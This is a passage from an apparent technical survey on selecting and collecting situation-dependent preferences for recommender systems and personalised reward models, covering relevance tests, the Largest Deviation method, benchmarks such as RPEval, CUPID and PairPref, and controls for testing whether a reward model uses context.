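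The first two tests each couldn't be used on two of the six factors because their requirements weren't met. The Freeman–Halton test could be used on all six, and wherever more than one test applied, the results agreed. Ratings were related to the companion, the day of the week, the opening weekend and the willingness to recommend the film, but not to the month or the year.

A factor can also fail a test because there is too little data. Odić and colleagues therefore calculated how many ratings they needed for a 95% chance of detecting a fairly small effect. They needed between 365 and 710, depending on the factor. Their collection was large enough, so the negative results for month and year are informative.

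Next they added the factors to matrix factorisation, with a separate adjustment for each user under each condition. Compared with using no context, adding the four relevant factors made the predicted ratings more accurate, while adding the two irrelevant ones or all six together made them less accurate.

The experiment is weaker evidence for selecting contextual factors than it appears. One of the four relevant factors was the willingness to recommend the film, the kind of feature that Baltrunas and colleagues had complained about, and the experiment included no run without it. The month was also at a disadvantage because it has 12 conditions. The average user gave 17 ratings, so the model had fewer than two per month to learn from, compared with about six for each of the three kinds of day. Some of the harm may have come from this shortage of ratings.

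The adjustments also couldn't change a recommendation, because each one moved a user's predictions for all films by the same amount. A second model adjusted the prediction for each film separately under each condition, which can reorder the list. It did worse than using no context, even with only the relevant factors, because the average film had fewer than eight ratings. The second model's result is the one that matters for reward models. The tests above would also pick out a factor that only changes how much people like everything, so a developer would have to test whether a factor changes which answer people choose.

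### How chance produces relevant factors

Testing more irrelevant factors raises the chance of a false find, meaning that an irrelevant factor passes the test. At the usual 5% threshold, each irrelevant factor has a 5% chance of passing. If a designer tests twelve of them and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false find is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With twelve factors, the threshold becomes 0.004, which brings the chance of any false positive back to about 5%. For the six factors in the film data, it would be 0.008. The day of the week, with a p-value of 0.02 on the Freeman–Halton test, would no longer count as relevant. The companion, at 0.01, would be borderline.

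The second round of ratings from Bolzano shows how this can happen. For churches and monasteries, Baltrunas and colleagues list two conditions that changed the ratings, night-time (p = 0.046) and being far away (p = 0.056). The full list includes p-values as high as 0.09. If the team tested 20 conditions for churches and accepted anything below 0.10, chance alone would produce two false finds on average.

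The risk of mistaking an irrelevant factor for a relevant one is greater with written context, because a developer can split a paragraph about a user into any number of candidate factors. Testing 100 irrelevant factors at the 5% significance level gives five false positives on average, and a 99% chance of at least one. A stricter threshold needs more data to detect real effects. Using half of the comparisons to find promising factors and the other half to confirm them may need less.

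### Asking only for what would change the prediction

The survey and the tests produce one list of factors, for everybody or for a type of place. Braunhofer and colleagues wanted to choose separately for each user and item, because their app would otherwise show 14 screens of questions whenever someone rated a restaurant. Their method, Largest Deviation, asks for the factors that would change this particular prediction most. For user u, item i and condition c, the impact is

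impact = f_c × | r̂(u, i, c) − r̂(u, i) |

Here r̂(u, i, c) is the predicted rating under the condition, and r̂(u, i) is the prediction without context. The share of all ratings that have the condition, f_c, gives common conditions more weight because predictions for them are more reliable. In the researchers' example, the model predicts that Alice would give skiing 5 stars in sunshine, its prediction without weather data is 3.5, and 20% of ratings come from sunny days. The impact of sunshine is therefore 0.2 × |5 − 3.5| = 0.3. A factor's score is the average impact of its conditions, and the app asks about the factors with the highest scores.

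Averaging lowers the scores of factors with many conditions. Suppose one factor has two conditions, another has ten, and every condition would change the prediction by one star. Because the shares f_c add up to 1 within each factor, the first factor scores 1/2 and the second 1/10, although knowing either would change the prediction equally. Adding up the weighted impacts instead of averaging them would remove the difference.

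Braunhofer and colleagues tested the method on CoMoDa, the film dataset with 12 factors, by simulating an app that asks questions. They trained the model on a quarter of the ratings, then added another half, revealing only the conditions for the one to four factors that the method had asked about. They measured the errors on the last quarter. They repeated this with 20 random splits and compared Largest Deviation against U, the Freeman–Halton test and a standard method that avoids overlapping factors.

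With up to three factors, Largest Deviation gave significantly better predictions than these three methods. Its error rose noticeably at four factors, and beyond four the methods hardly differed. All 12 factors in CoMoDa were supposed to be relevant to films, so passing a relevance test evidently doesn't make a factor worth using. A second dataset, from the travel site TripAdvisor, had only three factors to choose from, and the differences between methods were small. Braunhofer and Ricci (2017) later reported that Largest Deviation also outperformed the alternatives on further travel data.

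Choosing factors at random also did fairly well. Braunhofer and colleagues think this is because a random choice gives every factor a chance to show its effect. Largest Deviation chooses factors using the model's current predictions. If the model has too little data from families to detect that children matter, it predicts no change, so the system doesn't ask about children and never collects the data that would correct the prediction. Adding a few random questions to a better method would help to correct such mistakes. Braunhofer and colleagues don't recommend purely random questions, which would include asking about a tourist's budget for a place with free entry.

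### Preferences that a language model should ignore

In principle, a language model can do without any of this, because it can read the whole description of a situation and ignore whatever is irrelevant to the request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with RPEval, a benchmark for assistants that remember what users like. In one example, a user asks for audio to fall asleep to, and their stored profile mentions a love of music with a strong rhythm. The profile is accurate, and it is about music, but following it would keep the user awake.

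Each test case pairs a request with a remembered preference, and the model has to decide how to use it. It can ignore the preference, offer suggestions that fit it alongside general ones, or let it determine the answer. GPT-4.1 generated the cases, and people checked the 953 in the test set. The table shows how often humans and models made the right decision, in percent, for each correct answer:

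| | Ignore it | Mix it with general suggestions | Let it determine the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 86 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 84 | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38 | 78 | 82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 28 | 34 | 96 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 58 | 82 |

The prompt included an instruction to judge whether the preference applied. When a request came with several preferences, humans classified all of them correctly 73% of the time, while the models did so 2% to 6% of the time.

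Feng and colleagues trace the failures to what they call attraction bias. A language model writes one token at a time, and words already in its input become more likely in its output. When a user asked for a gift for a cat, irrelevant preferences in the profile raised the probability of words such as "reunion" and "lively", and the answer drifted towards a party. On this account, an irrelevant preference harms the answer just by being in the input.

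They also suggest, on thin evidence, that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences because they pay closer attention to their input. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, but the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst of all, and all four models are older than today's best. Still, in *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found a related pattern in messages to third parties, where a user's usual style may be out of place. The models that followed stored preferences most faithfully also applied them most often where they didn't belong. Neither reasoning ability nor prompts asking models to be selective fully solved the problem.

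People notice when an assistant relies too heavily on what it remembers about them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), users preferred the answer based on their stored memories 43% of the time when the assistant used those memories conservatively, and 35% of the time when it used them aggressively.

### Why some judges are not distracted

RPEval and BenchPreS tested models that write answers. The evidence is mixed for reward models and judges, which only have to evaluate answers. The 13 safety judges that Alloula and colleagues tested were largely unaffected by irrelevant explanations. But *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) reports that irrelevant context makes verdicts less stable for judges that read both text and images, and in *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), adding raw user profiles lowered the accuracy of reward models.

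*UXBench Pro* (2026) allows a rough estimate of how much of an evaluator's reaction to a user's profile is misplaced. When the evaluator couldn't see the profile, it preferred the answer written without it in 62.5% of comparisons. When it could, this fell to 54.8%. Replacing the real profile with a scrambled one removed only 57% of that shift. The other 43% or so, about three percentage points, came from having a profile in the input rather than from accurate information about the user.

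Part of the disagreement probably comes from how obviously irrelevant the context was. Alloula and colleagues took their irrelevant explanations from other cases, so a judge assessing a question about alcohol might receive the definition of an unrelated slang word, which is easy to dismiss. A user's love of rhythmic music is much harder to dismiss when the request is for audio, because it is about the right person and nearly the right subject. The judges also chose between only two labels, so attraction bias had less text to affect than it would in a full answer. If this explanation is right, a test with obviously unrelated context will make a reward model look more robust than it is.

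### What a selection step could look like

One response is to decide which parts of the context are relevant before the model sees them. *When More Data Is Not Enough* (Askour and Merimi, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for this. Askour and Merimi gave a language model the catalogue of a large furniture retailer in Saudi Arabia and told it about a customer who wanted to make a bedroom feel more spacious. The model could receive up to five facts about the retailer's situation. Two were relevant, a competitor's bedroom promotion and a fashion for mirrors. The other three concerned candles, a bankrupt sofa supplier and surplus wallpaper. Askour and Merimi ran all 32 combinations of the facts five times for each of two invented customers.

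They scored each list of recommendations from 0 to 1 for whether it served the request, reflected the relevant facts and obeyed the shop's rules. On average, a relevant fact raised the score by 0.023 and an irrelevant one lowered it by 0.034, even though the instructions told the model to ignore irrelevant facts. The model largely ignored the sofas. It sometimes searched for candles but almost never recommended them, and the score still fell by 0.029 because better products got less attention. It did recommend wallpaper, which the rules excluded, and the score fell by 0.060. A smaller check with GPT-6 Astra found effects in the same direction.

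The gain from relevant facts comes partly from the scoring, which gave lists points for containing beds, nightstands and mirrors. The harm from wallpaper is more convincing because it broke a rule. For each customer, the best smaller set of facts also scored higher than all five together (0.94 against 0.88, and 0.92 against 0.76), but scores varied by at least this much between repeated runs of the same condition.

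Trying every combination is possible with five facts, but 20 facts have more than a million combinations, so a practical method has to score facts without trying them all. The usual shortcut is to keep the facts most similar to the request, but Feng and colleagues found that similarity alone can't filter out irrelevant memories. The rhythmic music, for example, would easily pass such a filter. *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (2026) instead trains a selector to pick records from the user's history. A language model answers using those records, and the quality of the answer determines which records the selector favours next time. The selector considers the records together, because the value of one depends on which others are present.

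Feng and colleagues propose a method that uses the request to decide how a preference should apply. For each way of using the preference, a language model writes the request the user would have made if that were the intention. The method ranks the options by how closely these requests match the real one, ranks them again by how plausible they are given the profile alone, and chooses the option with the lowest sum of ranks. For the sleep audio, ignoring the preference might rank first on wording and second on plausibility, for a total of 3. Letting the preference decide might rank third on wording, since someone who wanted loud music would have asked for it, and first on plausibility, for a total of 4. Mixing the two might rank second and third, for a total of 5, so the method would ignore the preference.

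On real failures from a commercial assistant, this method used all the preferences correctly in 73% of cases, compared with 48% for an ordinary prompt. Simply reminding the model to check whether each preference applied reduced the figure to 13%. On RPEval's own cases with several preferences, the method reached only 24%, though the best simple prompt reached 7%.

None of these systems selects context for a reward model that compares answers, but Largest Deviation suggests how one might work. What follows is an inference from the recommender method. A developer would split the description of the situation into separate facts, then measure how far each one moves the gap between two answers:

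change = | gap with the fact − gap without it |

In the armed-robbery example, the formal answer leads by 0.2 when the audience is unknown and trails by 1.4 for the teenagers' workshop, so specifying the audience changes the gap by 1.6. Suppose the profile also mentions that the user loves detective novels, and this detail moves the gap from +0.2 to −0.6. That change of 0.8 looks important, but it may only be attraction bias, with the reward model scoring the livelier answer higher because the profile mentions crime fiction. Largest Deviation can't distinguish this bias from real relevance, because it measures relevance by how much the model's scores change.

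To test whether a fact matters, the developer would show it to some raters but not others and compare their choices. If 55% choose the formal answer without knowing the audience and 20% choose it when told it is for the workshop, about 26 comparisons in each group give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A shift from 55% to 50% would need about 1,600 in each group, so it makes sense to use the model's reactions to choose which facts to test first and to add a few at random, as Braunhofer and colleagues' results suggest. The developer should also test each kind of request separately, since a fact may matter for a speech but not for a legal definition, just as distance mattered for castles but not for cycling.

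Largest Deviation's weighting by frequency is reasonable when an app is deciding what to ask every user, but it should not carry over to facts already in the conversation, where it would be dangerous. Suppose one medical question in 500 concerns an animal, and knowing this moves the gap between two answers about a painkiller by 5 points. The weighted impact is 0.01. A preference for bullet points that appears in 30% of profiles and moves the gap by 0.2 has a weighted impact of 0.06. A selector that kept only the higher of the two would keep the formatting preference and drop the fact that the patient is an animal.

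## Collecting preferences that depend on the situation

Comparing raters who know a fact with raters who don't shows whether the fact changes their choices. But a rater who reads that an answer is for a safety workshop for teenagers only imagines running it, and may choose differently from someone who will. A developer could instead look for people who are preparing such a workshop, or search past conversations for signs that a user was preparing one. These three sources of data differ greatly in cost and are prone to different errors.

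### Imagined, real and inferred situations

Ratings for imagined situations are easy to collect because one person can consider many situations in a single sitting. In the second round of ratings from Bolzano, Baltrunas and colleagues asked people to rate each place four times, once in general and once under each of three imagined conditions. Twenty people gave 1,272 ratings this way. Collecting the same data from real visits would have required sending people back to the same museum in the rain, in the heat and with children.

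Some of the answers are plausible, such as the rise in the average museum rating from 3.0 to 3.8 when people imagined rain. It is harder to believe that an active mood and a lazy mood each lowered museum ratings by 1.2 points. These two averages rest on only nine and six ratings, but the questionnaire may also have distorted the answers. People who have just rated a museum and are then asked to rate it again while imagining a lazy mood may take the question as a hint that the mood should matter.

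Asking people who are in the situation avoids the hint, but somebody has to create the situation or wait for it, then find people in it. The sample is therefore usually small, with a large random error. It may also be unrepresentative. For example, tourists who visit a museum in a heatwave probably like museums more than most tourists do.

Behavioural data takes almost no extra effort to collect because apps already log it. Baltrunas and colleagues suggest treating a visit as a sign that the place suits the circumstances, but warn that such signs are noisy. For example, a family may visit the museum in the rain only because the cable car has closed. The log can also record the wrong context. If Ana watches a film with the children on Saturday and rates it alone on Monday, the timestamp links her rating to the wrong day and the wrong company.

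### Real hunger and supposed hunger

The most direct study of the gap between real and imagined situations is *Context-Aware Users' Preference Models by Integrating Real and Supposed Situation Data* (2008), by Ono, Takishima and colleagues. They noted that researchers usually collected either a little data in real situations or a lot in imagined ones, and complained that nobody took the difference seriously. Combining a little data from real situations with a lot from imagined ones significantly improved the precision of their model of food preferences.

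To combine preferences reported in real and supposed situations well, a researcher has to know how they differ. In *Context-Aware Preference Model Based on a Study of Difference* (2009), Ono, Takishima, Motomura and Asoh asked people the same question twice, once in the real situation and once in the supposed one. They built a "difference model" from these pairs and used it to construct the preference model. Asoh, Motomura and Ono (2010) then analyzed the differences for meals, using an Internet survey.

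*Gaussian Process Latent Variable Model Factorization for Context-aware Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a dataset that apparently comes from this work. It covers 212 people, 20 menus and three levels of hunger, and each rating is labeled real or supposed. After some conflicting ratings were removed, 5,554 remain. The full table has 212 × 20 × 3 × 2 = 25,440 cells, so about 22% are filled, which is very dense for data with context.

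People rated differently in real and supposed situations. Baltrunas and colleagues cite the 2009 study's finding that people exaggerate the effect of a supposed situation, and they tried to avoid this in their survey. One likely reason for the exaggeration is that the question draws attention to the context. Someone imagining hunger thinks about hunger, while someone who is actually hungry also thinks about the price and about having eaten curry yesterday.

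The simplest difference model would be a single ratio. Suppose imagined hunger raises the rating of a large curry by 1.5 stars, but in the paired answers, real hunger raises it by only 0.9. Real hunger then has 0.6 times the imagined effect. If a noodle dish has only supposed data, in which hunger raises its rating by 1.0 star, the corrected estimate is 0.6 stars. This assumes that people exaggerate by the same ratio for both dishes, and a better model would let the ratio vary.

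None of these studies involved reward models, but the same exaggeration could make a reward model prefer the wrong answer when tone has to be weighed against something else. Suppose 60% of people who are really preparing the workshop would choose the casual answer about armed robbery, while 80% of raters who imagine preparing it do so. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the casual answer scores 0.4 higher in the real situation and 1.4 higher in the imagined one. It wins in both, so checking only which answer ranks first would not reveal the exaggeration. Now suppose the formal answer is also more accurate, which adds 1.0 to its score. In the real situation, the formal answer should win by 0.6, but a reward model trained on the imagined choices would prefer the casual one by 0.4.

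### Which factors people think matter

A designer can also ask people which factors influence them. *Relevant Context in a Movie Recommender System* (Odić, Tkalčič and colleagues, 2012) compared users' opinions about which context is relevant with the results of statistical detection.

The factors users call important probably differ from those statistically related to their ratings. Someone may call mood important after one bad evening at the cinema, although their ratings hardly vary with mood. The day of the week may be related to ratings without anybody noticing, perhaps because people save long films for Saturday. A mismatch doesn't prove the users wrong, because statistical tests can also give wrong results.

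Opinions about which factors matter are therefore more useful for drawing up a list of candidates than for making the final selection. Baltrunas and colleagues used their survey of imagined influences this way, and proposed that the ratings could then come from real situations, imagined ones or both. A shorter list also makes it more practical to collect ratings in real situations, which is another reason to ask only for factors that influence the prediction, as Braunhofer and colleagues recommend.

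### Judging for somebody else

Annotators who judge answers for an invented user must imagine both the situation and the person in it. Developers increasingly use language models to play the user instead, much as GPT-4 Turbo did for the synthetic preference reversals. This costs far less than paying people, but the model's judgments may be wrong in ways that more data from the same model won't reveal.

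Zhang, Liu and August (2026) measured how closely language models' verdicts match human ones in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*. They took 550 real conversations from 50 users of a public chatbot and extracted statements about each user, such as "user is a Java developer". Three paid annotators and five language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, then looked at 3,969 pairs of a statement and a new request, and decided whether the statement should affect the answer.

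The annotators said yes about 20% of the time, the models 40% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of cases in which two judges agree, and p_e is the share in which they would agree by chance if each said yes at random at their usual rate. Kappa averaged 0.43 between two annotators, 0.60 between two models and 0.30 between a model and an annotator.

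Much of the shortfall could come from the models marking too many pairs as relevant. Suppose an annotator marks 20% of pairs as relevant, and a model marks those same pairs plus enough others to reach 50%. They agree on 70% of pairs. Chance agreement is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5, so κ is (0.7 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.4. That is the highest κ possible at these two rates, because the model has already marked every pair the annotator did.

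The high agreement between models is a reason for caution when using a panel of them as annotators. Averaging removes errors that differ from model to model, but these models largely share the same errors, so even a unanimous panel may favour personalisation too much.

Zhang and colleagues improved a small model, Qwen3-4B, by using reinforcement learning to train it on the annotators' decisions. The share of its selections that the annotators also considered relevant rose from 27% to 61%, higher than for any of the five larger models, but the share of relevant statements it found fell from 94% to 67%. Before training, it had treated a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question.

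In the last part of the study, the five models wrote personalised answers using only statements that the annotators had approved. The annotators compared each answer with a generic answer to the same request and rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones. Every judge model gave higher ratings than the annotators did. The best judge's ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with the human ratings, and reward models trained on the human ratings reached about 0.3.

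A correlation of 0.3 sounds dismal, but the annotators' own ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325. Standard formulas for averaged ratings suggest what a fourth annotator would have achieved against the average of these three:

0.325 / √((1 + 2 × 0.325) / 3) ≈ 0.44

So the best judge did nearly as well as a human stranger. The reward models did worse, but they were very small by current standards, with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer.

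The annotators didn't know the users either, except through old conversations, so the human judgments in the comparison are also supposed data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal judge is the person who will receive the answer. The study shows that models judge differently from people who imagine the user, but it can't show whose judgments are closer to the user's own.

Several open-weight models rated answers higher when they mentioned the user's attributes outright, with openings such as "Given your interest in machine learning", while the annotators hardly cared. The models that wrote such phrases most often also tended to reward them most as judges (a rank correlation of 0.90, from only five models). A reward model trained on these models' ratings would probably learn to reward such phrases, whether or not the rest of the answer suited the user.

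### Inferring preferences from past conversations

Chatbot developers have more conversations than any other kind of data on user behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' study used statements about users drawn from conversations, and many were bad. Annotators judged an additional 22% problematic when the conversations were real instead of synthetic. Of 1,225 doubtful statements, 54% were overgeneralisations, such as the conclusion from one translation request that the user was learning French. Another 16% presented the content of a task as a fact about the user, such as the five years of marketing experience in a fictional cover letter.

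Both errors treat something true of one situation as a lasting trait of the person. The person needed French for one letter, and the system will now record them as a student of French. In a small trial, a checking step fixed most of these errors. A classifier trained on the annotators' labels flagged unsupported statements, the original model revised them, and the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

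*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can link a preference to the situation it came from. In its example, a researcher revising a paper wants to stress classical methods when working with Dr. Chen, who has objected to newer ones, but computational methods when working with Dr. Park, who favours them. An assistant that has seen both kinds of conversation should favour computational methods when the researcher next mentions Dr. Park.

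Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated nearly all the data. For each of 252 invented people, it wrote eight contextual factors, such as a colleague, a place or a tool, and paired each with a preference. One model then played the person and another the assistant. The simulated person asked for help, mentioned the factor, and criticised the replies without stating the preference directly, until a reply fully satisfied it. Human annotators checked that the conversations revealed the preference and that the new request did not. Kim and colleagues revised about 9% of the cases by hand.

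Each test case contains eight past conversations and a new request. The model has to work out the unstated preference behind the request. There are 252 cases of each of three kinds:

- **Consistent.** At least one past conversation involves the same factor and the same preference as the new request.
- **Contrastive.** The history also contains a different factor with the opposite preference, as with Dr. Chen and Dr. Park.
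- **Changing.** The person used to have the opposite preference about the same factor and has since changed their mind.

GPT-4o scored the answers by splitting the true preference and the model's guess into separate requirements and matching them. If the true preference has three requirements and the model guesses four, two of which match different requirements, precision is 50% (two of four guesses) and recall is 67% (two of three requirements).

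None of the ten models did as well as that overall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest, with 49.1% precision and 64.6% recall. The table gives the F-measure, in percent, for four of the models. The last column gives their scores when they saw only the past conversations that shared the preference behind the new request.

| Model | Consistent | Contrastive | Changing | All | Relevant conversations only |
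|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.6 | 54.1 | 54.5 | 55.8 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.9 | 48.5 | 47.4 | 49.3 | 70.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.2 | 38.3 | 48.4 | 43.0 | 65.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8 | 24.7 | 37.4 | 28.6 | 52.5 |

The last column shows that finding the right conversations was a large part of the problem. Kim and colleagues read 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst answers and found that 86% used a preference from the wrong context. Writing a suitable answer was much easier. Most models scored over 9 out of 10 for satisfying the true preference when the researchers told them what it was.

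Surprisingly, most models did best when the person had changed their mind. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to rely on recent conversations. In these cases the current preference tends to appear late in the history, so a model can identify it without detecting the change. The same tendency would produce the wrong answer for the researcher who worked with Dr. Chen yesterday and is working with Dr. Park today.

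All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are out of date. Newer models still have difficulty selecting what is relevant, at least in part. In Zhang and colleagues' test a year later, annotators judged fewer than 40% of the statements that GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 considered relevant to be so. That test used lasting traits instead of preferences tied to a situation, so its figures aren't comparable with those from *CUPID*.

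*CUPID* also shares the weakness of supposed data. A model invented the preferences and made them depend sharply on the situation because the test requires this. Real people may want much the same from an assistant whichever colleague is involved, and they rarely keep criticising replies until they are fully satisfied.

### Choices, prices and the other option

The form of the question also affects the answer. Lee, Mazar and Morewedge (2026), in *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less Than Preferences...*, use "context" to mean the structure of a decision (when the options arrive, whether the question presents them as gains or losses, and which other options are on offer) rather than circumstances such as a weekend or a companion. Across 22 studies, they found that this kind of context influences people less when they name a price for each option than when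 they choose between them.

In one experiment, 400 Americans compared two macarons delivered sooner with three delivered a week later. Some could have the two macarons now, while for others both deliveries were about a year away. The table shows the percentage who preferred the three macarons.

| How people answered | Soon | In about a year | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| By choosing | 43 | 88 | 45 |
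| By naming prices | 76 | 88 | 12 |

The price results exclude people who valued both options equally, but people asked to choose couldn't declare a tie, which could have distorted the comparison. A second experiment, on home cleaning, let choosers declare a tie. The share choosing six cleanings later over three sooner still rose from 35% to 81% when both options were delayed. Among people who named prices, the reported effects imply that nearly everyone valued the six cleanings more, whether or not both were delayed.

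Lee, Mazar and Morewedge think this happens because money brings to mind the prices of similar things outside the experiment. Three macarons cost more than two in a shop, whenever they are delivered. Lee and colleagues therefore expect prices to help only when the options differ on something related to market price. Larger flats cost more, so a price would be a steadier guide when the flats differ in size. But blueberry yogurt costs the same as cherry, so naming a price wouldn't help someone who can't decide between them.

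Reward models usually learn from choices, the format that was more sensitive to the structure of the decision. One effect studied was the attraction effect, in which adding an option that is similar to A but clearly worse makes A more popular relative to B. In annotation, if raters see three answers and one is a clearly worse version of the formal answer, the formal answer may gain votes without being any better for a lawyer or a teenager.

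This doesn't mean developers should replace comparisons with ratings, because a score out of ten isn't a price, and raters have no market price to recall for an answer about armed robbery. The theory implies that a rating would need some other outside standard. A developer could supply one by showing every rater the same few example answers with fixed scores, but the 22 studies didn't test this inference.

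A less sensitive method is not always better. Someone who wants two macarons now may simply want a macaron now, and prices partly hide this. A developer building a reward model for different situations wants raters to be influenced by the audience and the purpose but not by a third answer on the screen, so a format that weakened both influences equally would be no improvement.

### Dividing a budget between real and imagined situations

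The numbers in this example are invented. A developer has $6,000 to measure how far each of 40 situations shifts raters' choices between formal and casual answers from their usual choices, which the developer already knows. A comparison costs $1 if the rater imagines the situation and $20 if the rater is actually in it, because the developer has to find such a person. Raters who imagine a situation overstate the shift by 15 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points across situations.

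If all the money goes on imagined situations, each gets 150 comparisons. The expected squared error for one situation is

0.25/150 + 0.05² + 0.15² ≈ 0.027

which is a typical error of 16 points. The 0.25 is the variance of a single choice between two equally popular answers. Nearly all the error comes from the exaggeration, so buying more imagined comparisons would hardly reduce it. If all the money goes on real situations, there is no exaggeration, but each situation gets only 7.5 comparisons on average and the typical error is 18 points.

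The developer can instead spread some real comparisons over all 40 situations, use them together to estimate the average overstatement, and subtract it everywhere. With n imagined comparisons per situation and N real ones in total, the squared error becomes roughly

0.25/n + 0.05² + 0.25/N

| Share of budget on real situations | Imagined comparisons per situation | Real comparisons in total | Typical error (points) |
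|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 150 | 0 | 16.3 |
| 10% | 135 | 30 | 11.3 |
| 40% | 90 | 120 | 8.6 |
| 70% | 45 | 210 | 9.6 |
| 100% | 0 | 300 | 18.3 |

With 40% of the budget, the developer gets three real comparisons per situation. That is too few to measure any one situation, but the 120 comparisons together are enough to measure an error that all the situations share. The first $600 alone removes almost a third of the typical error.

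The best split depends on the assumptions. For a single situation, 300 real comparisons would give an error of about 3 points, and imagined ones would be unnecessary. If people overstated the shift by only 5 points on average, collecting only imagined comparisons would give an error of 8.2 points, slightly lower than with the 40% split. If the overstatement varied by 15 points between situations instead of 5, the 40% split would give an error of 16.5 points, because one average correction can't fit every situation.

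An average correction also can't fix cases where raters imagine the opposite of what people in that situation prefer. Raters may be sure that teenagers want a casual tone, while people who run workshops have learned that teenagers find it embarrassing. Where such a mistake would be serious, 20 real comparisons from that situation would cost $400 and would usually be enough to reveal a strong reversal.

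## Testing whether a model uses the situation

Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on comparisons held out of training. This accuracy can be high even if the model ignores the situation. For many requests, one answer is better in every situation, perhaps because the other contains a mistake, and a model can pick the better answer without information about who is asking or why.

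Suppose a test has 100 comparisons. In 60 of them, the same answer is better whatever the situation. The other 40 form 20 reversed pairs. Each pair uses the same request and the same two answers twice, once for legal research, where the formal answer is better, and once for the teenagers' workshop, where the casual one is better. Model A ignores the situation and always picks the answer that is better in general. Model B uses the situation but is worse at judging answers.

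| | Model A (ignores the situation) | Model B (uses it) |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer always better, 60 comparisons | 60 right | 48 right |
| Reversed pairs, 40 comparisons | 20 right | 32 right |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reversed pairs with both halves right | 0 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

Model A gets one half of every reversed pair right, so it never gets both. (Model B's figure assumes that its eight errors fall in eight different pairs.) A model that ignores the situation picks the formal answer with the same probability p in both halves, so it gets both right with probability p(1 − p). This is at most 25%, so a clearly higher pair score shows that the situation affects the model's choices.

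### Withholding, shuffling and reversing

Reversed pairs are one of three controls a developer can use. The simplest is to withhold the context. Pitis and colleagues did this with their preference-reversal data, and accuracy fell to about 50%. Model A would still score 80% without the context, which would show that a model can pass the test without it.

A model that can use the context may still lose little accuracy when the context is withheld, because the same information is available elsewhere. In *UXBench Pro*, evaluators preferred answers written with the user's profile in 50% of comparisons when there had been no earlier dialogue, but in 41% when there had. The dialogue presumably revealed some of what was in the profile. The answers can also reveal the situation. If one of them begins "For your teenagers", describing the workshop to the reward model adds little information.

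The second control, shuffling, gives each case the context of a different case. If accuracy stays the same, the model was reacting to the presence of a context and not to the information in it. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that shuffling and withholding can lead to different conclusions about reward models that score solutions to maths problems. On average across four benchmarks, a language model got 64.4% of problems right, and 66.2% when a reward model chose the best of eight solutions. With the problem removed from the reward model's input, the figure was still 66.0%. But pairing solutions with the wrong problems disturbed the scores more than removing the problems did, and changing the numbers in a problem disturbed them most.

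Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward models mainly check whether the parts of the input are consistent with each other. A worked solution repeats much of the problem, so removing the problem leaves nothing for the solution to contradict. The best-of-eight test used a small reward model from 2024, with 1.5 billion parameters, but the lesson for testing still applies: a developer who only withheld the problem might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use it.

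Shuffled contexts are often too easy to recognise as wrong, so *Less Is Personal* (2026) uses several kinds of replacement to test whether a short user profile captures something specific to that user. The loosest swaps the whole profile for another person's. The strictest replaces a record with one from another user that has similar content and is about as relevant to the request. If the strictest replacement doesn't make the results worse, the profile was helping by supplying a useful example, regardless of whose it was.

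Tests should also measure the model's choices, not its scores. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) notes that the scores of all the answers to a prompt can shift together without changing the answers' ranking. If a wrong context lowers the scores of the formal and casual answers by 3 points each, the model looks sensitive to the context, but it still prefers the same answer.

Reversing, the third control, changes the context so that the other answer becomes the better one and keeps everything else fixed. It is the most direct test, but the change must reverse the preference. *Using Context Is Not Enough* swapped the labels on a simulated user's past choices and kept a swapped history only if every simulated user who fitted it would prefer the other answer. Without this check, a model that kept its original prediction might have been right. The paper also tested telling the model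 to pay attention to the labels. With this instruction, the share of correct predictions that changed after the swap rose from 7% to 9% on one dataset and fell from 21% to 8% on another.

### Choosing a suitable reply and writing one

*PairPref*, published in September 2026, applies the reversal control to assistants that remember what a user likes. In one of its cases, a user who enjoys only food hot enough to numb the mouth asks "What should I order?" at a noodle restaurant. The user is eating alone in one situation and, in the other, sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce. The user still has the same preference in the second situation, but it shouldn't determine what the assistant recommends.

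The benchmark has 1,227 such pairs, covering 45 preferences and eight kinds of change, such as a change in who the recommendation is for, how much time there is, or what the user can afford. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the requests and situations. It also wrote four replies for each pair: one that follows the preference, one that departs from it and mentions doing so, one that departs from it without mentioning it, and one that answers an unrelated question. A second model checked the pairs. The researchers gave a third model only the request and the replies, and dropped any pair for which it chose the preference-following reply more than once in three attempts.

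Each model received a list of 16 memories that included the preference, then the situation, sometimes some unrelated conversation, and finally the request. It chose one of the four replies in the selection track and wrote its own answer in the free-generation track. A pair counted as a success only if the model used the preference where it applied and ignored it where it didn't. DeepSeek V4 Flash judged whether each written answer relied on the preference and whether it suited the situation. The table shows the results in percent.

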